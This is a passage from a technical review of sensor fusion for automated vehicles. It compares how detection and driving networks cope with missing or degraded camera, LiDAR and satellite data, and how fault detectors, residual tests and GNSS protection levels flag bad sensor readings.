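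The trained policy could still drive with both the laser and the camera blocked. The test was fairly easy, because the track had no obstacles or other cars and the ten numbers the policy still received included the car's distance from the centre line. For noisy sensors, not missing ones, Liu and colleagues report that performance fell by 9.8% with Sensor Dropout and by 51.7% for a baseline. The baseline also had a different design, which chose between three single-sensor policies.

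Modality dropout has since become common in much larger networks. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) used it with a probability of 0.15 to train a detector that combines cameras and LiDAR. The detector's mAP falls from 74.9% with both sensors to about 64% without cameras (85.2% of the original score) and about 50% without LiDAR (67.3%). The researchers credit modality dropout, but their network also estimates each sensor's reliability in each grid cell and uses several successive frames, and the figures do not separate these effects.

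Training a network with complete sensor loss does not necessarily prepare it for partial loss. In another test, the LiDAR lost part of its field of view, and MambaFusion scored only 46.0%, apparently worse than it would have done with no LiDAR at all. A likely reason is that modality dropout removes all the LiDAR features at once, so the network was never trained on an empty sector beside a normal one. It may well have treated the missing sector as free space.

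One broken device removes all the LiDAR data on a nuScenes car, which has only one LiDAR, but on the port truck with seven it leaves a gap in coverage or thins out the points. The result for a partly blind LiDAR therefore fits the truck better than the more favourable figure for complete loss. Solgenia, with its single LiDAR, is more like the car, although a network trained on streets has not been trained to recognise quays or other boats.

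### Passing on whichever sensor is left

A simpler approach is to skip the fusion step when only one sensor is available. In SB-BEVFusion, the camera and LiDAR encoders produce feature arrays of the same size. If both sensors are available, the network averages the two arrays. If only one is available, the network passes on its array unchanged. The same later layers process the result in either case.

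Averaging helps here because the average of two arrays has roughly the same scale as either one, so the later layers receive numbers of a similar size whether one sensor is working or both. Averaging the remaining array with a block of zeros would halve every number.

Essl and colleagues trained the later layers on three versions of every example: both sensors, LiDAR only and cameras only. The table compares the resulting detector with the others. The CMT figures come from Li and colleagues. The approximate figures for MambaFusion are calculated from its score with both sensors working and the retention that Narayanan and colleagues report.

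| Detector | mAP with both | LiDAR only (retention) | Cameras only (retention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.4% (0.84) | 1.1% (0.02) |
| CMT | 70.1% | 60.0% (0.86) | 0.3% (less than 0.01) |
| UniBEV | 64.2% | 58.2% (0.91) | 35.0% (0.55) |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4% | 64.5% (0.96) | 20.0% (0.30) |
| MambaFusion | 74.9% | about 64% (0.85) | about 50% (0.67) |

SB-BEVFusion loses very little performance without cameras, but without LiDAR it falls well behind UniBEV. Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV's advantage comes from the attention step it applies to camera features before placing them on the grid. Their own training method may also have limited SB-BEVFusion, because they kept the encoders fixed and trained only the layers after them. The camera encoder therefore could not learn to extract more information for use when LiDAR is missing.

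All five detectors perform better without cameras than without LiDAR. Cameras cannot measure distance directly, and a detection box in the wrong place counts as an error even if the object is real. Part of the loss is unavoidable because no fusion method can fully restore information that the remaining sensors do not collect.

None of these tests shows how the networks would cope with losing radar or satellite positioning. Essl and colleagues discarded the radar data in nuScenes. They say their method could include radar but that they have not tested it with radar.

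### Predicting the missing features

Another approach is to fill the gap with an informed guess instead of zeros. ModalPatch does this by adding a module to an existing detector without retraining it. The module stores the features from the last six frames. When a sensor's data is missing, it predicts the current features by adding a learned change to the most recent ones:

predicted features now = last features + predicted change

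Training is straightforward because the recorded data is complete. The software hides the current frame, has the module predict its features, and compares the predictions with the real features. A second part of the module estimates how uncertain the predictions are at each location and uses the other sensor's features to correct them.

Li and colleagues dropped each sensor's frames independently at random. The table gives the mAP of CMT with and without the module.

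| Share of frames missing per sensor | CMT alone | CMT with ModalPatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| 10% | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| 30% | 42.9% | 58.8% |
| 50% | 27.2% | 44.2% |

Because the drops are independent, both sensors are missing at once in 9% of frames at the middle level and in 25% at the highest. The detectors without the module find nothing useful in those frames. ModalPatch can still estimate where objects are from earlier frames, which the other methods in this section cannot do.

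The gaps in this test are short, however, averaging two frames when half the frames are dropped at random. The overheated LiDAR on the port truck sent no data for up to 328 seconds, or about 3,280 scans. When a sensor stops sending data, ModalPatch stores its own predictions as if they were real data, so after six frames its memory for that sensor contains only predictions. ModalPatch also cannot predict a person who steps out from behind a container after the sensor has failed.

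When a sensor failure lasts, the result still depends on how well the detector works with the remaining sensor. When CMT had only cameras and half of their frames were missing, ModalPatch raised its score only from 0.02% to 0.17%. ModalPatch is therefore best suited to brief interruptions, such as those caused by a loose connection or an overloaded data link.

*FuseAdapt* (Zhang and Tan, 2026) uses prediction only during training. Its network performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. A second copy of the network, the teacher, receives data from all the sensors, while the main network receives data from a random selection. A small predictor learns to reproduce the teacher's features for one of the missing sensors, using only what the main network has extracted from the others. The deployed network runs without the teacher or the predictor, so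 it does not reconstruct the missing sensor's features, but training has taught it to extract more of the shared information from the remaining sensors.

The usual measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the annotators assign to that class by the number that either assigns to it, and averages the results over the classes. Zhang and Tan tested all 15 possible combinations of inputs on a material-recognition dataset with four kinds of image. Training with dropout alone gave an average mIoU of 43.7%, and adding the prediction task raised it to 52.9%. The gain was largest for the least informative inputs. With only an image of the angle of polarised light, mIoU rose from 13.6% to 37.6%.

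FuseAdapt and an older network, CMNeXt, were also tested on a driving dataset with an ordinary camera, a LiDAR and an event camera, which records changes in brightness. Without the ordinary camera, FuseAdapt's score fell from 77.3% to 54.0% and CMNeXt's from 46.7% to 3.1%. Part of the difference comes from the large pretrained vision model FuseAdapt builds on, but CMNeXt's drop is another example of a network depending on one sensor.

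Even working sensors do not always improve the result. On the materials dataset, Zhang and Tan compared the full set of inputs with each smaller set, image by image. The full set gave the better result in about 82% of 1,428 comparisons. In the rest, the extra inputs brought no benefit or made the result worse.

### Choosing a branch for each object

The approaches so far treat a sensor as present or absent for the whole scene, but its usefulness can vary from one object to the next. A distant pedestrian may be clearly visible in an image yet return only a few LiDAR points, while LiDAR may locate a nearby truck more accurately than a camera.

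SARFusion handles a missing sensor with three parallel branches: one uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features and one uses both. Like other transformer detectors, it starts with a set of queries, each representing a possible object at some position. For each query, a router uses the sensor features around that position and a summary of conditions such as weather and light to calculate a probability for each branch. It then sends the query to the branch with the highest probability.

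During training, the designers degrade or remove one sensor and teach the router to choose the branch for the other sensor. Training the branches first and the router last gave an mAP of 71.1%, compared with 65.7% for training everything at once. A router trained from the start has to choose between branches that cannot yet detect anything reliably.

Without routing, the three branches scored 52.4%, far below the 70.7% of a single fusion branch. The full system scored 71.1%, only slightly more than a single branch in clear conditions. Routing helps more in simulated bad weather, and in fog SARFusion scored 69.2% while CMT scored 61.4%.

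For sensor failures, Zhao and colleagues report only how the router divided the queries. It sent most of them to the camera branch when the LiDAR failed and to the LiDAR branch when the cameras failed. This routing is sensible, but it does not show how many objects the detector still found. If all queries go to the camera branch, the detector can do no better than that branch alone.

### Practice with faults, or a signal that something has failed

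The methods differ in the information they need about missing data. SB-BEVFusion needs a signal for each sensor indicating whether its data is available. ModalPatch can replace a missing frame only after it has been identified as missing, and FuseAdapt excludes absent sensors before combining the rest. In the test of sensor loss by Liu and colleagues, the software also had information about which inputs had failed. SARFusion's router has to infer from the features which inputs have failed.

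The two distance sensors show how much such a signal can help. Suppose the first one is wrong by 10 metres a tenth of the time, and the software must use the same weights whether or not the sensor is faulty. The sensor's effective error variance is then 1 + 0.1 × 10² = 11 m², and the best weights are about 0.27 for the first sensor and 0.73 for the second. With these weights, a fault shifts the fused distance by 2.7 metres instead of 8, but the standard deviation with healthy sensors rises from 0.9 to 1.5 metres. The mean squared error over all cases is about 2.9 m².

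If the software receives a reliable fault signal, it can use the original weights while both sensors work and switch to the second sensor alone during a fault. The mean squared error is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 4 ≈ 1.1 m², and normal operation loses no accuracy.

A network can do better than fixed weights even without a signal, because a sudden disagreement of 10 metres is a sign of trouble. But when only two sensors disagree, the network cannot tell from this which one is wrong.

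This example also helps to explain why making the networks robust to missing sensors reduces their performance so little when every sensor works. Most of them have information about which inputs are missing, so they do not have to compromise between full and partial input. With both sensors, SB-BEVFusion scores half a point higher than BEVFusion on mAP but about half a point lower on the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed. FuseAdapt's prediction task raised its score with all four inputs from 56.7% to 57.6%. However, Liu and colleagues found slightly lower final performance with Sensor Dropout, and UniBEV scores 2.7 points less than BEVFusion, though the two also differ in design. ModalPatch leaves healthy data unchanged but slows the detectors from an average of 5.3 to 4.9 frames per second.

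A signal of this kind helps only if the fault detector notices the fault. Essl and colleagues also tested their network, SB-BEVFusion, with sensors that were degraded but still sending data. The network had no signal to exclude the degraded images, so it averaged them in. At the highest level of "camera fog", its detection score was 36%, compared with 70% when the cameras were missing altogether. If the fog affected only the images, as the name implies, switching off the cameras would have nearly doubled the score.

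However, leaving out a degraded sensor can make a network perform worse. The same researchers removed most of the LiDAR's laser beams. With the few that remained, UniBEV scored slightly lower than with cameras alone (40% versus 42%), but SB-BEVFusion scored clearly higher (32% versus 24%). A rule for excluding sensors therefore has to suit the particular network, and engineers have to test the two together.

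Training a controller without a sensor's signal can be enough to prepare it for losing that sensor, if the sensor hardly matters. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) tested learned policies for simulated walking robots by making one sensor report either zero or a constant large value. The fault sharply reduced the performance of a policy trained with SAC, a common learning algorithm. When the researchers added noise to that sensor during training, the policy learned to ignore the sensor and became much less sensitive to the fault.

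The sensor was unnecessary for walking well, but the ordinary policy had come to depend on it, probably because the sensor had always behaved normally in training. Removing inputs that a controller does not need therefore protects it against their failure with little loss of performance. This approach does not suit a truck's LiDAR, because a policy that learned to ignore it would drive worse every day to cope with a rare fault.

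### An early case from traffic signals

Traffic signals were an early test of these ideas in infrastructure. Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, trained a network to control a simulated junction of four roads, with traffic volumes based on detector data from a real one. In one version, the network chose which group of movements had a green light and could change its choice every ten seconds. Another version adjusted the length of the green phases once per cycle.

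Its main inputs are queue lengths, which existing systems can already estimate. For each green phase p, the network receives only the longest queue among the lanes that the phase serves:

s_p = max(q₁, q₂, …)

If two lanes have queues of 12 and 9 cars and the detector for the shorter queue fails, the input is still 12. If the detector for the longer queue reports zero, the input falls to 9, which is wrong but plausible. The network does not receive a combination of values that was absent from its training data.

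The maximum does not protect against a detector that reads too high. If one lane wrongly reports 40 cars, the network receives 40, whatever the other detectors report, and may give that lane's phase too much green time. Rodrigues and Azevedo also give the network the time since each phase was last green. This comes from the signal's own clock, not from a detector, so the network has some information it could use to keep the other roads from waiting indefinitely.

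They also use ordinary dropout, which removes individual units, between the layers of the network, and say it is key to coping with failed sensors. When a network has only a handful of inputs, this can serve a similar purpose to modality dropout, because it keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one input.

The reward in training depends on the same queue lengths. If such a controller kept learning after installation, a faulty detector would distort both the network's inputs and its reward. A phase might appear to be working well only because its detector had stopped counting cars. Engineers can avoid this by ending the learning before installation, or by suspending it as soon as they suspect a fault.

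### From finding objects to controlling a machine

Rodrigues and Azevedo measured travel time and delay, which a traffic controller is supposed to reduce. Most of the other results in this section measure how well a network finds or labels objects in recorded data. The recorded car drives the same way whatever the network detects, so missing a pedestrian lowers the score but never makes the car brake late.

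Mean average precision (mAP) can also hide the losses that matter most, because it weights every object class equally. MambaFusion detects ten classes and scores 93.4% for pedestrians. If a fault made it miss every pedestrian but left the other nine classes unchanged, its mAP would fall from 74.9% to 65.6%, a retention of 0.875. That is higher than the 0.852 it achieves without cameras. Nothing suggests that the real loss is concentrated on pedestrians, but the average alone is not enough to rule it out. A safety case would need the results for each class.

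Detection scores also depend on distance. With all sensors working, MambaFusion scores 80.0% for objects within 20 metres and 56.0% for those beyond 30 metres. The nuScenes tests extend only to 50 metres. A detector that keeps most of its score after a fault could therefore be adequate for a port truck, which has a short stopping distance, but useless for a train.

The objects also differ. With all sensors working, MambaFusion scores 49.3% for trailers and 32.8% for construction vehicles, a class that includes cranes. These are among its lowest scores. Narayanan and colleagues point out that construction vehicles make up only 0.7% of the labelled objects in training and vary greatly in shape. Trailers and cranes are common in container terminals. An operator would have to train the network on local data and measure its retention again, because the published figures are based on a different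 mix of objects.

A controller also depends on steady detections. If an object goes undetected in one frame out of three, the average score may still look acceptable, but a planner that reacts to each frame could brake and accelerate repeatedly. Computing time adds to the problem, because at the 4.9 frames per second that Li and colleagues measured on a desktop graphics card, a truck at 21 km/h travels about 1.2 metres between results.

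Tests in which the controller's actions have consequences come closer to answering these questions, but most are simulations, which can also mislead. Raffin and colleagues also tried two controllers on a real four-legged robot, with all sensors working. The SAC policy walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot. A simple controller that repeated a fixed rhythm without sensor feedback slowed from 0.55 to 0.36. Raffin and colleagues had deliberately left out the usual training methods for narrowing the gap between simulation and reality, so the result is not typical of careful engineering. Still, the ranking of the two controllers reversed on the real robot, and a ranking of fault-tolerant controllers could also change.

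## Detecting bad sensor data and reducing its influence

In the earlier example of two distance sensors, a reliable fault signal cut the mean squared error from 2.9 to 1.1 m². A fault detector has to produce that signal. The simplest detectors check only that a device is running and that its data is recent. Others compare the data with a prediction, and some newer fusion networks estimate how reliable each part of an image or scan is.

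### Checking the device

A heartbeat is a short message that a sensor sends at fixed intervals while it is running. The receiving computer restarts a timer with each message and raises an alarm if the timer runs out. For a LiDAR that delivers ten scans a second, a limit of 0.25 seconds allows for one lost scan but triggers the alarm if two in a row are lost. A truck at 21 km/h travels about 1.5 metres in 0.25 seconds.

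A sensor can keep sending heartbeats while its data is out of date, so software also compares the timestamp on each reading with the current time. This works only if the sensor itself sets the timestamp and its clock is right. If a downstream computer stamps images as they arrive, an image that spent half a second in a queue looks new.

A frozen camera may pass both checks. But a working camera's pixels are slightly noisy, so two raw images in a row are almost never identical, even when nothing in view moves. Software can therefore detect a frozen camera on a truck waiting under a crane by looking for exact repeats, unless image compression has removed the noise.

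Many devices also monitor their own temperature, supply voltage or motor speed. A satellite navigation receiver offers two other useful readings: the gain of its input amplifier, which adjusts automatically to keep the signal level constant, and the carrier-to-noise density, which measures how clearly each satellite's signal stands out. Under a bridge, the satellite signals weaken but the gain hardly changes, because those signals are already far below the background noise. A jammer adds power at the input, so both the gain and the carrier-to-noise density fall. *GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC)* (Kazim et al., 2026) uses both readings from an off-the-shelf receiver to detect jamming. Spoofing is harder to detect this way, because false signals can look clean and need only slightly more power than real ones.

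None of these checks can detect that a LiDAR has been knocked one degree out of alignment. The sensor still runs normally and its data arrives on time, so software can find the error only by comparing the data with something else.

### Comparing sensors with each other

When two sensors disagree, software needs a third source to settle by vote which one is wrong. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, describe the usual form of this method, in which several sensors measure the same quantity and software suppresses faulty readings. They do not rely on it, because they expect redundant sensors to suffer from the same interference. If a truck has two satellite receivers and one LiDAR, for example, a spoofer that deceives both receivers can make the vote pick the wrong answer.

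Software can also check sensors that measure different quantities against each other. If a vehicle's wheel speed is 5.8 metres per second, its satellite-measured position should advance by 58 centimetres every tenth of a second. The software can predict the next position from the wheel speed and compare the satellite measurement with that prediction.

### The residual test

The residual r is the difference between a measurement z and its prediction ẑ:

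r = z − ẑ

A large residual does not prove a fault if the prediction was rough to begin with. The test therefore divides the residual by its expected spread. If the errors of the prediction and the measurement are independent, their variances add up, and the software raises an alarm when

|r| / √(σ_p² + σ_m²) > k

where σ_p and σ_m are the standard deviations of the prediction and the measurement, and k is the threshold.

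Suppose motion sensors predict a truck's position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a satellite receiver measures it with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The expected spread of the residual is √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2 centimetres, so with k = 3 the alarm threshold is about 31 centimetres. If the receiver suddenly develops a bias of 3 metres, the residual is about 29 times the expected spread, and the test detects the fault on the first reading.

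The same bias can go unnoticed if it builds up slowly. Suppose the receiver gives ten readings a second and its position drifts by 10 centimetres a second, so each reading is 1 centimetre further off than the last. Because the receiver's stated variance is so small, the filter moves its estimate 96% of the way to each new reading, and the next prediction starts from there. The residual stays at about 1 centimetre while the position error grows to 3 metres in 30 seconds. To catch the drift, the software needs a prediction that does not depend on the receiver, such as a position from LiDAR and a map.

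### Fewer false alarms, slower detection

The test also raises alarms when nothing is wrong. If errors follow a bell curve, a healthy sensor exceeds three standard deviations with probability p = 0.0027. At ten readings a second, the average time between false alarms is

1 / (10 × 0.0027) ≈ 37 seconds

A truck that braked every 37 seconds would be useless. One remedy is to wait for three exceedances in a row. If the errors are independent, the average time becomes

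1 / (10 × 0.0027³) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

Even at this rate, a fleet of 100 trucks that each test one sensor would have a false alarm about every 14 hours.

A large fault exceeds the threshold every time, so waiting for three exceedances in a row delays the alarm by two readings, or 0.2 seconds, during which the truck travels another 1.2 metres. Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the bias is exactly three standard deviations, noise pushes the residual over the threshold only half the time. The average wait is then two readings for a single exceedance and 14 for three in a row.

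The figure of 59 days depends on independent errors, and real errors tend to persist. Suppose that after one exceedance the next reading also exceeds the threshold with probability q = 0.9, while the overall share of exceedances stays at 0.0027. The exceedances then come in runs. New runs start at a rate of p(1 − q) per reading, and a share q² of them last for at least three readings, so the rate of false alarms is

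10 × p × (1 − q) × q² ≈ 0.0022 per second

or one every seven to eight minutes. The table counts each run as one alarm. The last column assumes independent noise.

| Rule | Time between false alarms, independent errors | Time between false alarms, q = 0.9 | Average wait for a fault of three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exceedance | 37 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| Three in a row | 59 days | 8 minutes | 1.4 seconds |

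When errors persist this strongly, waiting for three exceedances hardly reduces the false alarms but still delays the real ones.

Errors on the road can persist for much longer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, drove a test car 22 kilometres through Hong Kong with a satellite receiver and an inertial unit. Of the horizontal position errors, 79.2% exceeded three times the standard deviation the software had calculated, compared with the 0.27% expected under a normal distribution. The error averaged 7.2 metres in the north direction alone, and the researchers suspect that slowly changing signal delays in the upper atmosphere caused it. Because the error changed slowly, 1,310 readings taken once a second were equivalent to only about 24 independent ones.

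The residual tests rejected fewer than 40 of some 20,000 satellite measurements. The thresholds were stricter than three standard deviations, but the tests probably rejected so few mainly because the satellites' errors had a common cause. A delay that varies smoothly across the sky can shift the estimated position by metres and still leave the measurements largely consistent with each other.

### What a protection level promises

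Aviation developed a more formal approach for satellite positioning, called integrity monitoring. According to the survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), it uses an alert limit and a protection level. The alert limit is the largest position error the application can accept. The protection level is a bound on the true error, which the software calculates from the current measurements so that the error is very unlikely to exceed it without an alarm. Hu and colleagues set the probability of this at 1 in 10 million for each calculation. The vehicle can use the position as long as the protection level is below the alert limit.

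The software needs more satellites than the minimum to calculate this bound. Four unknowns (three coordinates and the receiver's clock error) require at least four satellites, and each further one provides a check. The method that Hu and colleagues use works through a list of possible faults, which includes each satellite, each whole constellation (such as GPS or Galileo) and every pair of these. For each possible fault, the software recalculates the position without the suspect measurements. If the position moves by more than a threshold T, the software withdraws the protection level. Otherwise, it looks for the smallest protection level PL that satisfies

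2Q((PL − b₀)/σ₀) + Σ pₘ Q((PL − Tₘ − bₘ)/σₘ) ≤ allowed risk

Here Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The first term covers normal operation, with position uncertainty σ₀ and an allowance b₀ for small constant errors. The sum covers each fault m, with prior probability pₘ. A fault can shift the position by almost Tₘ without triggering an alarm, so the sum includes Tₘ. With σ₀ = 2 metres, no constant errors and an allowed risk of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the first term alone requires a protection level of 10.9 metres.

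On the 22-kilometre drive, the horizontal protection level averaged 12.9 metres and always exceeded the true error. The position was usable 87.7% of the time with an alert limit of 15 metres, but only 3.5% of the time with a limit of 10 metres. In a second test, among tall buildings that blocked almost 70% of the sky, the protection level again exceeded every error, including one of 56 metres. However, the position was usable only 20.8% of the time with the 15-metre limit. A truck between container stacks would probably need an alert limit well below a metre. Ports can use RTK corrections, which this test did not, but they would need protection levels designed for RTK faults such as cycle slips.

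Hu and colleagues warn that their drives do not confirm the promised risk. With no failures in 24 independent samples, the true failure rate could still be around 12%, about a million times the promised rate. The promised rate is also per calculation, so at one calculation a second, the risk could add up to as much as 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The researchers also added artificial faults to the recorded data. The software screened out a sudden 60-metre error on one satellite. When several GPS satellites had different errors of up to 80 metres, the software took six seconds to withdraw the protection level. A truck at 21 km/h would travel 35 metres in that time. When an error grew by 2 metres a second, the test for that fault peaked at 73% of its threshold. Older measurements from the same satellite remained in the filter's 15-second memory, so leaving out only the newest one did not remove the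 whole fault. The position error stayed within the protection level in all these tests, but the researchers say that testing one slow fault is not enough to show this would hold in general.

The method also assumes that few satellites are faulty at once. Hu and colleagues put the probability of a fault on any one satellite at 1 in 100,000. In the Hong Kong data that Zhang used, buildings blocked the direct path for 39% of the signals. Many of these signals have only small errors, but the others must be screened out before the calculation. Zhang warns that protection levels become unreliable when bad measurements dominate.

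Learned detectors could help with the screening, but they miss many signals that have no direct path. On data from Aachen in Germany, Zhang's most accurate network detected 42% of these signals, and only about half of its alarms were right. A simpler classifier detected just 1% of them but still had an accuracy of 80%, because it labelled almost every signal as good and most of the signals were.

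Calling a calculated bound a protection level can therefore give a false sense of safety. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026) discusses how to track vehicles through road tunnels with cameras, an acoustic fibre-optic cable and satellite fixes taken outside the tunnel. It proposes a degraded state when the bound exceeds the alert limit and a fallback state when the bound is invalid. But it treats the bound only as a candidate protection level until tests show how often it holds, how often it wrongly indicates safety and how quickly alarms follow a fault.

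### Reliability maps inside a fusion network

Rejecting a whole sensor discards good data when mud covers only a third of a lens. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents VG-SAF, a driving network that estimates reliability separately for each small area, or cell, of the camera image and the LiDAR scan.

Ordinary driving data has no labels for the reliability of each pixel, so the researchers create labeled data by damaging good data. Their software simulates eight camera faults, such as mud, glare and motion blur, and five LiDAR faults, such as a blocked sector. For each damaged frame, it saves a mask M whose value at each pixel ranges from 0 (intact) to 1 (destroyed).

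The network learns to output a variance V for each cell, meaning an estimate of how uncertain its result is there. The usual training method makes V match the size of the network's errors, but errors are an imperfect guide to damage. An empty stretch of road may be easy to label correctly even in a badly damaged image. Tao and colleagues therefore also train V towards a target that depends on the mask:

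V_target = V_clean × e^(αM)

V_clean is the variance for the same cell in the undamaged frame. With α = 3, the value used for most outputs, the target is about 4.5 times V_clean for a half-damaged cell and 20 times V_clean for a destroyed one.

The network then uses the variances to reduce the influence of bad data before it plans a path. A local gate multiplies the features in each cell by

e^(−ηV)

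where training sets η. If η were 0.1, a cell with a normal variance of 1 would keep 90% of its strength, and a cell with a variance of 37 would keep 2.5%.

A second weight, called trust, divides influence between the camera and the LiDAR as a whole. It depends on the 25th percentile of the variance across each sensor's cells. If mud covers a third of the lens, many camera cells are still good, so the camera keeps most of its trust while the local gate suppresses the muddy part. Each sensor's trust stays between 0.15 and 0.85, so the network never discards a sensor completely. A cell's final weight is its local gate multiplied by its sensor's trust.

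#### Driving with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues tested VG-SAF in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They compared it with TransFuser, a network that combines camera and LiDAR features without estimating their reliability. Each fault lasted for the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

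| Damaged sensor | TransFuser | VG-SAF |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 42.6 ± 5.9 |
| LiDAR | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 44.9 ± 5.4 |
| Both | 24.5 ± 7.0 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

VG-SAF scored higher in all three cases, and its lead was largest when both sensors were damaged. The scores varied too much between runs for any single difference to be conclusive with only three runs each, but a real benefit is likely because VG-SAF had the higher score in each case.

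The study reports no score for undamaged sensors, so readers cannot calculate retention. It also does not test switching off the damaged sensor and driving with only the healthy one. The scores are still low in absolute terms. With a damaged camera, VG-SAF completed 91% of the route on average, but infractions roughly halved its score.

In a separate test, the researchers switched off parts of the weighting. With both sensors damaged and no weighting, the error in the planned path peaked at about 1.3 metres. At the same level of damage, trust alone reduced the error to about 0.4 metres, and trust with the local gate reduced it to about 0.3 metres. Most of the benefit therefore came from shifting weight between the sensors, which needs much less detail than a map of every cell.

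#### Where the estimates fail

VG-SAF barely responds to a shift in the camera's colours. Its variance rose to only 1.1 times the normal level, while the other 12 simulated faults raised it to at least 3.2 times. One reason is that colour shift counts as minor damage in the masks, averaging 11% in this test. For that level of damage, the training formula sets a target of only about 1.4 times the clean variance. Tao and colleagues do not know whether the weak response affects driving. It could matter for traffic lights, which signal by colour.

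The variances of the two sensors are also not fully comparable. When the researchers degraded the LiDAR and camera data together, the weight of the LiDAR features fell sharply but that of the camera features rose, because the LiDAR variance covers a wider range. If the signal disappears, the cell-by-cell estimates can no longer locate reliable data, although the network's overall uncertainty still rises.

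All the driving tests were run in simulation, with the same 13 types of fault used in training. The routes and random settings were new, and some faults were more severe than in training, but real mud or a failing laser may look different from the simulated faults. Each fault was also present from start to finish, so the tests did not measure how the network handles a sensor that fails during a drive.

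### A similar method on real recordings

*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability for the camera only. Its network performs panoptic segmentation, which gives every LiDAR point a class and separates individual objects, such as two parked cars. During training, software damages an image and measures the distance d between its features and those of the original. A small network learns to predict d from the damaged features alone. The fusion step multiplies the camera features by e^(−d), using the predicted d, and adds the result to the LiDAR features, so a useless image barely changes them.

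On nuScenes recordings, UP-Fuse scored 80.7% with both sensors on panoptic quality, a combined measure of how well a network finds and outlines objects. Without camera images it scored 73.7%, only 1.2 points below its LiDAR-only version. Three rival fusion networks fell 4.2 to 5.0 points below their own LiDAR-only versions, although the researchers had retrained them with the same simulated camera losses. The networks differ less in the share of their two-sensor score that they kept without camera images, which was 0.91 for UP-Fuse and 0.90 for the best rival. That rival's LiDAR-only version was stronger than UP-Fuse's, so despite its larger drop it scored only 1.3 points below UP-Fuse without camera images.

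A test in natural darkness is more informative because the damage was not simulated. The researchers trained all the networks on daytime scenes and tested them at night. The competing networks scored 2.1 to 3.1 points below their LiDAR-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points above its own. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) describes losses like those of the competing networks as a recurring failure of sensor fusion.

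UP-Fuse has no such estimate for the LiDAR. Errors from missing or false LiDAR points affect the fused data at full weight, and they also distort the camera features, because the network uses LiDAR distances to place each pixel. UP-Fuse would therefore offer little protection to the port truck with the overheated LiDAR. The tests cover only labelling recorded scenes, not driving.

### Surprise as a fault signal

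Training on simulated faults prepares a network mainly for those faults. Zollicoffer and colleagues avoid this limit with a world model, a network that learns to predict what its sensors will deliver next. At each step the model forms one estimate of the situation from the past alone, p, and another that includes the new data, q. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much the new data changes the estimate:

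surprise = KL(q ‖ p)

This works much like a residual test. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, so a shift of three standard deviations gives a surprise of 4.5.

If the surprise is unusually high, the software tries leaving out sensors and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. N sensors have 2^N combinations, so the researchers rank the sensors by surprise instead of trying every combination, and lose little performance. They also train the model with random inputs missing (modality dropout), because otherwise a missing sensor would raise the surprise.

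Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted up to five inputs in the CARLA simulator with noise, glare, random brightness changes or delay, and gave the controller no information about the faults. They report that their method kept higher rewards than a normally trained controller as more inputs failed. However, at least one input was always healthy, and some inputs were overhead maps drawn by the simulator, which no sensor on a truck could provide.

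When the inputs repeated outdated frames, performance still fell steadily as the delay grew, probably because these frames resemble what the model has just seen and so differ little from what it predicts. A timestamp check would catch many of these delays with very little computation.

Real events can also cause surprising readings. If a person steps out from behind a container, the images from the first camera to capture them will differ from the model's prediction. A rule that prefers the least surprising sensors might then drop the only camera that shows the person. Engineers would have to test for this failure specifically, because a high average reward could hide it.

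### The case for a separate health signal

A network's uncertainty output depends on the same features as its driving decisions. If a fault does not change those features, it does not change the uncertainty either, as the colour-shift result suggests. The quality of such estimates can also vary with the type of fault. In UP-Fuse, the correlation between predicted and actual feature damage was 0.96 when a camera image disappeared completely, 0.73 in simulated fog and 0.64 for random colour changes. For the colour changes, the prediction therefore accounted for about 41% of the variation in damage (0.64 squared).

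The variance can even fall when the data gets worse. Many networks rescale the numbers between their layers using averages collected in training. Tao and colleagues trained VG-SAF on a mixture of clean and damaged frames, and found that these averages then suited neither kind. Under severe damage, the variance could drop to its minimum across the whole frame, so the worst data received the highest confidence. They solved this by freezing the averages before the mixed training began. Another team could easily overlook the problem because the network would still behave normally on clean data.

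Tao and colleagues suggest adding an external health signal or a fallback policy for a complete outage. Heartbeats, timestamps, amplifier readings and residual tests can provide such a signal without using the network's features. Most of these checks are simple enough for engineers to verify line by line. The controller should treat a sensor as faulty if its "healthy" message does not arrive.

A separate signal has blind spots of its own, because self-tests miss fog and temperature sensors miss mud. The two distance sensors from the earlier example show how much missed faults matter. The better sensor is wrong by 10 metres a tenth of the time. If the software gives it full weight whenever there is no alarm, and the detector catches a share d of the faults, the mean squared error in m² is

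0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (4d + 64.8(1 − d))

The error is 64.8 when the software fuses a faulty reading at full weight. Fixed, cautious weights without any detector give an error of 2.9, so relying on a detector in this way lowers the error only if it catches more than about 70% of the faults. A detector that caught 42%, as Zhang's network did with signals that had no direct path, would raise the error to about 4.7.

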